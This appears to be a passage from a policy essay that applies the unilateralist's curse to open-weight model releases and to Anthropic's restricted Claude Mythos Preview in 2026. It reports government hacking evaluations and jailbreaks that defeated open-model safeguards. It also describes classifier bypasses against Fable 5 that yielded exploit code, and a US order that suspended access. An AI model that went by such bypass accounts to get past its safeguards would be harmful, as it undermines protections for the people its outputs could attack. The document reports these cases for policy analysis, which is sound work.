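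Controlled access can weaken the curse without changing anyone's opinion. A researcher convinced that her findings will help defenders can provide most of that benefit without publishing them in full, so she has less reason to act against more cautious colleagues. But controlled access restrains only those who choose to use it. Other teams can run similar protein-design tools, and any of them could find a comparable weakness and publish all the details.

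## Open-weight language models from LLaMA to Kimi K3

A single recipient can undermine controlled access to a language model, as Meta found in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the parameters, or weights, to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers.

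The leaker's motive is unknown, but a large group of recipients makes a leak likely even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had one chance in a thousand of leaking the files, the chance of a leak would have been 63%. Within weeks of the leak, programmers were running the smaller versions on laptops.

In July 2023 Meta itself released the weights of Llama 2 for free and allowed commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Mistral, a Paris company founded by former Meta and Google researchers, announced its first model that September with little more than a torrent link. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models, which their developers run only on their own servers.

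In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before answering. It did about as well on mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. DeepSeek's release had changed OpenAI's view of what was worth doing, and Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse does not include this kind of influence between developers.

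The largest releases of 2026 came mostly from China:

| Date | Model | Developer | Terms and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | Meta | Leaked by an unknown person |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | Meta | Free, except for the largest companies |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B, 7 billion | Mistral | Permissive licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Meta | Free, except for the largest companies |
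| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | DeepSeek | Permissive licence |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, 117 billion | OpenAI | Permissive licence, after adversarial testing |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, 1.6 trillion | DeepSeek | Open weights |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Moonshot AI | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | Small models that run on a laptop |
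| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, 320 billion | Z.ai | Permissive licence, after a two-week delay |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | Meta | Free for many developers, with commercial limits |

(Where a family has several sizes, the table gives the largest. Z.ai is the name that the Beijing company Zhipu uses abroad.)

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available, at a time when businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of American models. The weights were not public until 27 July, when Moonshot posted them with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

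### The lag behind closed models

Open-weight models have consistently been weaker than the best closed ones, and several groups have tried to measure the gap. They usually give both kinds the same tasks, find the closed model that scores about as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

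The two ends of that range come from different tests. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, each calling for a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website. Some suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and others need more than ten years' experience. The upper end comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Open models lagged further on the networks, but AISI has fewer networks than tasks and treats the result as weaker evidence. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it can't hack.

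The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the British figure for short hacking tasks but finds a longer lag in general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an earlier CAISI test that covered many abilities. Another study rated hacking tasks by how long they take a human professional and estimated the longest task that each model completes half the time. Jack Clark summarised that study in his newsletter, and 4o4 AI relays its result for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

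| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
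| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | Leading American models | About 8 months |
| 4o4 AI | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | Leading closed models | 5.7 months |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap between open and closed models in general ability at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. The estimates agree fairly well, given how much the evaluators' methods differed. The gap seems slightly smaller in hacking than in general ability, though this rests on very few models.

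All these figures measure past lags. An open model that matches a closed one from four months earlier may take much longer to match the latest closed models if those have just improved sharply. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made such jumps in April 2026. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

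UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks if somebody gave it a way in.

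GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, came closer. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3. However, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result from an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

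The lag also shows how long restraint can delay free access to a capability. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, OpenAI and Anthropic had each had a model with similar hacking ability for about four months. Either could have released the weights, but neither did. Their restraint kept the ability from being freely available only until another developer reached the same level. Toby Shevlane estimated a similar delay for GPT-2, of four to seven months, although the companies now build far more powerful models and spend far more on them.

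### Downloading a model and running it

A person who has downloaded Kimi K3 may not be able to run it. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, and a computer must hold them in fast memory to answer at a reasonable speed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run most AI models. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 64 would cost $128 an hour, or about $92,000 for a month of continuous use. Few people own such a machine, but a criminal group could afford to rent one for an afternoon.

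In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of when to publish dangerous models, Commey (2026) therefore separates the date the weights appear from the date a given actor can use them. For a model like Kimi K3, the second date depends on when that actor can get the chips and the skill to set them up. The delay after publication may be short for a government and long for a volunteer who maintains free software.

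Most people will use the model through a company that hosts it. Willison (2026) counted seven providers on one marketplace on the day the weights appeared. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, which restores some of the control that the developer gave up. But the hosts are also in a unilateralist situation, because any one of them can give a criminal access. If each of the seven independently had a 90% chance of turning a criminal away, a criminal who tried them all would have a 52% chance of being accepted by at least one.

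Moonshot also kept some commercial control through its licence, which Willison quotes. It requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year. Respectable businesses will comply because Moonshot could sue them, but the clause does nothing to stop people who are willing to break the law.

Size is less of a barrier to running other models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model runs on two desktop Macs with a combined terabyte of memory. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each word or part of a word, so the machines read less at each step. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the output of its larger Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open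 weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Even if a model needs a data centre, a weaker imitation of it may therefore soon run on laptops.

### Benefits and harms

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can keep their data private and adapt the model to a particular job. The developer cannot later change or withdraw it. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including part of its own, is impossible without the weights.

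Open models are also cheap, for criminals as well as small companies. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation on 20 November into Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American businesses from start-ups to the largest corporations were adopting Chinese models because these were inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, and one assistant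 built this way handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

The companies' choice of Chinese models is good evidence that they benefit from them, because they could have bought American ones. But the companies would consider only the effects on their own business, and the chairmen were worried about everyone else. The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of cheap equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei through small American telephone networks. Congress eventually had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Models may be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. The chairmen also reported that new licences required some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had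 considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because nobody can take back weights that a company already has. Beijing could cut off future versions, but not the ones Airbnb is running. This protects honest users, but it also makes misuse permanent. However, the chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary testing misses, and keeping a copy doesn't protect against that.

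Misuse is a separate danger, whichever country a model comes from. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and ban users, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The chairmen put the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removal may not even be necessary, since Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the government testers got similar results with other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after being asked a few more times, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

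There is now some evidence of real attacks. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models.

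It is hard to say how much of this harm to blame on open weights. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some of the attackers used closed models, so they had an alternative to open ones. The rise began shortly after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared, but nobody has shown that these models caused it. Still, open models now have a worse record than GPT-2 did. OpenAI looked for criminals using GPT-2 in 2019 and found hardly any, whereas in 2026 a government agency named open models among the tools that attackers used.

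### Developers who held back

Several developers of open models have shown some restraint, OpenAI most thoroughly with gpt-oss. Altman postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, saying that nobody can recall weights once they are released. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove the model's safety training, so its researchers removed it themselves. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and another at hacking.

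Neither version reached the level that OpenAI's policy classed as high risk, and both did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold. The biology version did slightly better than existing open models but did not advance the field much. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its methods. It was estimating what an attacker could do with the model, which is more relevant to an irreversible decision than how the unmodified model behaves. But OpenAI could test only the kinds of misuse it had thought of, using the training methods of 2025, and attackers will be able to use better methods on any copies that still exist.

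In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made public as its models approached superintelligence. Meta, which had published the weights of earlier models, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta planned to offer selected partners a private preview and said it might publish later versions.

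Meta's retreat from open weights ended within months. It published Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described the second release as a reversal. Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its own risk framework. While Meta's best model was closed, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot published large models, so Meta's restraint did not keep powerful models from the public. That restraint may have helped to drive American customers towards Chinese suppliers. The House chairmen concluded that the United States lacked an open model that could compete on price and performance.

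Z.ai's restraint is the most surprising, since it had already published GLM-5.2 without much hesitation. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. In a statement reposted by traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and called its plan a staged approach to release, the term OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

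The GPT-2 process took nearly nine months and had no fixed end, while Z.ai announced a date at the start. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws and warn the software's maintainers, but rarely enough for thousands of organisations to install the fixes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai's controls were temporary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August with a warning about open models of this kind, but Z.ai still published the weights.

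The eleven days between Kimi K3's announcement and its release served a similar purpose, whether or not Moonshot intended it. The British and American institutes tested the model in that time and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models, which gave Moonshot little reason to stop the release. It is unclear what would have happened if they had found the opposite, because neither institute had any authority over a company in Beijing.

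### Whether this is the curse

The prediction fits these events fairly well. Developers with strong closed models could have published an equivalent of each new open model months earlier and chose not to, and their choice stopped mattering once a less cautious developer could publish one. But the curse explains this only if the developers were trying to do what was best for everyone and the ones that published were too optimistic. The ones that published may instead have had other goals, or they may have been right that publishing was best.

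Some of their stated reasons concern the common good. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would spread power more evenly. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and free software developers, not just a few closed companies. Anthropic's analysts accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but think that it adds significantly to what criminals can do. The curse requires this kind of disagreement about whether a release does more good than harm.

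A sincere developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should treat its rivals' restraint as evidence against doing so. That evidence is weak in this market because OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to models, and would have kept their best ones closed even if publication were harmless. In the original model of the curse, with a step worth −1 or +1, an actor who cares only about the common good refuses the harmful step 84% of the time and the good one 16%, so her refusal multiplies the odds of harm by about five. Suppose instead that a company selling access would refuse 99% of harmful releases and 95% of good ones. Its refusal would raise the odds of harm by only 4%, so a thoughtful rival would be right to rely on it very little.

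Closed developers could make their restraint more informative by publishing the test results behind it. Joint testing would help for the same reason. If misjudgement is the problem, a few more weeks of evaluation by people with no stake in the release would help a great deal. The two institutes' work on Kimi K3 shows that evaluators in different countries can do this together.

The developers have also openly stated other aims. Zuckerberg wrote in the same 2024 letter that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones, and that selling access to models was not its business. Mistral said it wanted to build an alternative to an emerging oligopoly. DeepSeek's founder told an interviewer in 2024 that openness attracts talented people and that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage. These aims are respectable, but a company can achieve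 all of them with a release that leaves the world worse off.

National strategy is harder to separate from commerce. The House chairmen report that China's State Council has called for an open AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. They also say that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. The chairmen are hostile sources, and a State Council directive does not prove what any particular company intended.

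American politicians and companies now reason in much the same way. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay when Meta launched Muse Glimmer. In it, he argued for American open models and complained that US restrictions were helping foreign laboratories.

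Behaviour might distinguish these motives better than statements. A developer concerned with the common good should publish or withhold a model according to how dangerous it is, while one concerned with its own position should give away what it doesn't sell and keep what it does. The second pattern is easy to find. OpenAI gave away models weaker than the ones it charged for, Meta's early licences shut out its largest competitors, and Moonshot wants an agreement with any sizeable company that resells its work. But the most powerful model is usually both the most profitable to keep and the most dangerous to publish, so a cautious company and a greedy one would often make the same choice. Z.ai's delay is the clearest exception, since the company postponed a release it wanted to make and gave danger as the reason. However, it gave up very little by waiting and attracted a good deal of attention.

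If other aims decide what developers do, telling them to defer to the group will achieve nothing. In Commey's model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Suppose a release would earn a company $50 million and do $300 million of net damage to everyone else, and the company expects to bear a tenth of that damage. It will publish, because its $50 million profit exceeds its $30 million share of the damage. The company would decide differently if liability or fines made it bear enough of the harm, or if the profit were small enough.

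Governments can impose such costs only on companies within their reach, and at present they mostly want more open models from their own companies. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives. That would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because criminals can use American open models just as well, and a successful programme would give them more to choose from.

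The developers who published may also have been right, and for the earlier models this seems likely. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have been public for about three years, many researchers and small companies have used them, and no disaster is known to have depended on them. In probably the worst publicised case, which Reuters reported in November 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use against Meta's terms. If the early developers had deferred to the people who thought such models too dangerous, the pessimists would have been the spoilers, and the public would have lost something useful for little gain in safety.

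That record supports publishing GLM-5.3 less than it seems to, because the benefits and dangers both grow as models improve, possibly at different rates. A model that can break into a company unaided can do more damage in the wrong hands than one that writes plausible emails, though it can also help the company find its own weaknesses. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called GLM-5.3 another step towards "the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". If he is right that this proliferation is inevitable, the useful response is to prepare defences in the months before open models catch up, as AISI also advises.

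Most developers probably act on a mixture of these motives that varies between them. Mistral and Meta said openly that publishing helped their business, and believed that it helped the public too. Better evidence can correct such a company's error about the public benefit, but only a cost imposed from outside will outweigh the private benefit. Even a sincere developer that wanted to defer to its peers would have to decide which peers. Moonshot's closest peers are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which all publish their weights. If Moonshot had followed the majority view among them, it would have released Kimi K3, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have voted against release.

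## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access in 2026

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can choose who uses it and can change that choice later. In April 2026 Anthropic used that control to give organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could fix flaws in the software before attackers had a comparable model.

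### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model's hacking ability came from its general skill at programming and reasoning, and only the most skilled people were still better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

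Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon and thought some might not use it safely, so it wanted defenders to start at once. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output, and planned to refine its safeguards on a weaker model first. Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released to the public.

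Bostrom and colleagues advise an actor to treat others' restraint as evidence about her own judgement. Anthropic was the first to announce a model of this kind, so it had no one else's restraint to learn from. It assumed that others would not hold back for long and asked how best to use the time until then.

### When others caught up

A week later, OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It was a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests, and only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. Before the end of April, OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, a stronger model, to everyone.

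| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
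| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, after a US government order |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 | A few approved customers, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone again |
| Late August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as downloadable weights |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone, with safeguards |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners |

GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was withholding. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4, the basis of OpenAI's restricted model, succeeded 52.4% of the time.

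*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, explained why those scores were misleading. Some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests too easy to separate it from GPT-5.5. When the British institute ran the finished version on one of its simulated networks, the model completed an attack that no other model had completed, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

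Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools.

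This distinction matters for a claim in *Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute. It argues that Anthropic's restrictions contained the model but not its capability, because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle soon got comparable results from older public models. According to Epoch AI, the small open models in Aisle's work recognised several flaws that Anthropic had already publicised, which is probably easier than finding them in a large program. Aisle's results are also weak evidence about the ability to build attacks, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. The restrictions contained that ability for longer, since Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models in July.

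Nathan Lambert argued against alarm about an open-weight equivalent in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the announcement. He thought open models usually trailed closed ones by six to 18 months, which left time to prepare. He also guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, so publishing one would help skilled attackers but not every teenager. Hacking still worried him more than earlier scares about open models had, because the weaknesses in the world's software were clearly real and he did not know how many of them defenders could fix in time.

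GLM-5.3 soon undercut his estimates. It came out in August with only 320 billion parameters, and Anthropic's own analysts likened it to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Past trends had suggested that an open model would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, assuming that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April and that open models trail the trend by four to seven months. Irregular's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is weaker than the comparison implies. But defenders who had planned on a year before anyone could download a similar model had less than five months.

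### Whether the restraint was copied

OpenAI had begun its access programme in February, although its announcement of 14 April looked like an imitation of Anthropic's. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. The two developers probably decided separately to restrict access.

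They disagreed about whom to admit. OpenAI wanted to serve thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using identity checks and published criteria. It objected to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It also restricted the model that refused the fewest requests rather than the most capable one. OpenAI reasoned that the danger depends on the user and the safeguards as well as the model, and had said in advance that it expected its existing safeguards to be good enough for stronger models.

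Anthropic's restraint should have given OpenAI some reason to doubt this. Anthropic was turning away paying customers, which it would be less likely to do if it thought the model harmless, and it published its reasons. But it also gained a great deal of attention, and its partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. OpenAI published nothing that shows whether it gave Anthropic's decision any weight.

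Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's position. On 9 June, 18 days after saying that everyone's safeguards were too weak, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the release. In October it replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access, for which any qualifying security team could apply.

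Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is the most likely case of a developer copying the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, since it too began with selected security partners. The delay was also the last restraint that mattered for people who wanted a model without safeguards. The prediction that the least cautious capable developer determines the outcome therefore held for open weights. It fits the earlier releases of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic could monitor use of those models and reverse the releases by withdrawing access if necessary.

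### What defenders fixed

The delay was worthwhile only if defenders used it to repair software. After a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

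Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities by 2 November, of which 629, about one in eight, had been fixed.

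Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, had seen 421 fixes on the dashboard roughly two months earlier, around the time Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 100 flaws a month since, and at that rate the rest would take more than three years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

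More time with Mythos Preview would not have solved this problem. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They did not have to wait for a volunteer to make the repairs. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since in August its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

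Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards would have given attackers the best available tool for exploiting flaws while nearly all of those flaws were still unpatched. Restricting access was probably better than that, but it is less clear that it was better than an early release with safeguards. Epoch AI notes that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, whose general release led to no cyber catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at building attacks, so its record is only partial evidence about what would have happened after a general release of Mythos Preview.

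### Who chose the defenders

In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's decision the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but complained that outsiders could not check it. Anthropic had publicised the model's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms, and a tool that produces thousands of false alarms still needs experts to sort through the results.

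Anthropic later published some of the missing figures. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms that it had engaged, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 fixes, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202.

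By June, Schneier was objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic just said "trust us", and he flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review supports his doubts about finding flaws but not about exploiting them. The problems in the ledger give him good reason to want an independent audit.

Schneier also complained that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about whose systems to defend first. Hospitals, regional banks and the makers of industrial equipment use specialised software that fifty mostly large organisations are unlikely to examine. An attacker who knows that software well could still use a model like Mythos against it. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, adds that the European Union's cybersecurity agency spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access.

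Anthropic alone decided who would benefit from Claude Mythos Preview. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the first partners, and all of them also sell AI products or the computing that AI runs on. Early access could add to their power even if everyone involved means well. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse because Anthropic did not overrule anyone by keeping the model private.

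The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) develops that worry. It argues that limits on access concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and take money and attention away from making systems harder to attack. One of its examples is Anthropic's handling of requests to Fable 5 that might help users train a competing model on Fable 5's output. Anthropic at first passed these requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Two days after the launch, it apologised and made the switch visible.

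The charge of diverting money fits the US government better than Anthropic. Project Glasswing paid for work to find and repair software vulnerabilities as part of the restriction, while the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction the normal response because open models will catch up and other companies may use the precedent for worse purposes.

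### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was shutting down both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

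Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags one, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to word requests that got past the classifiers. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report and acted on it.

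Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried could also write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

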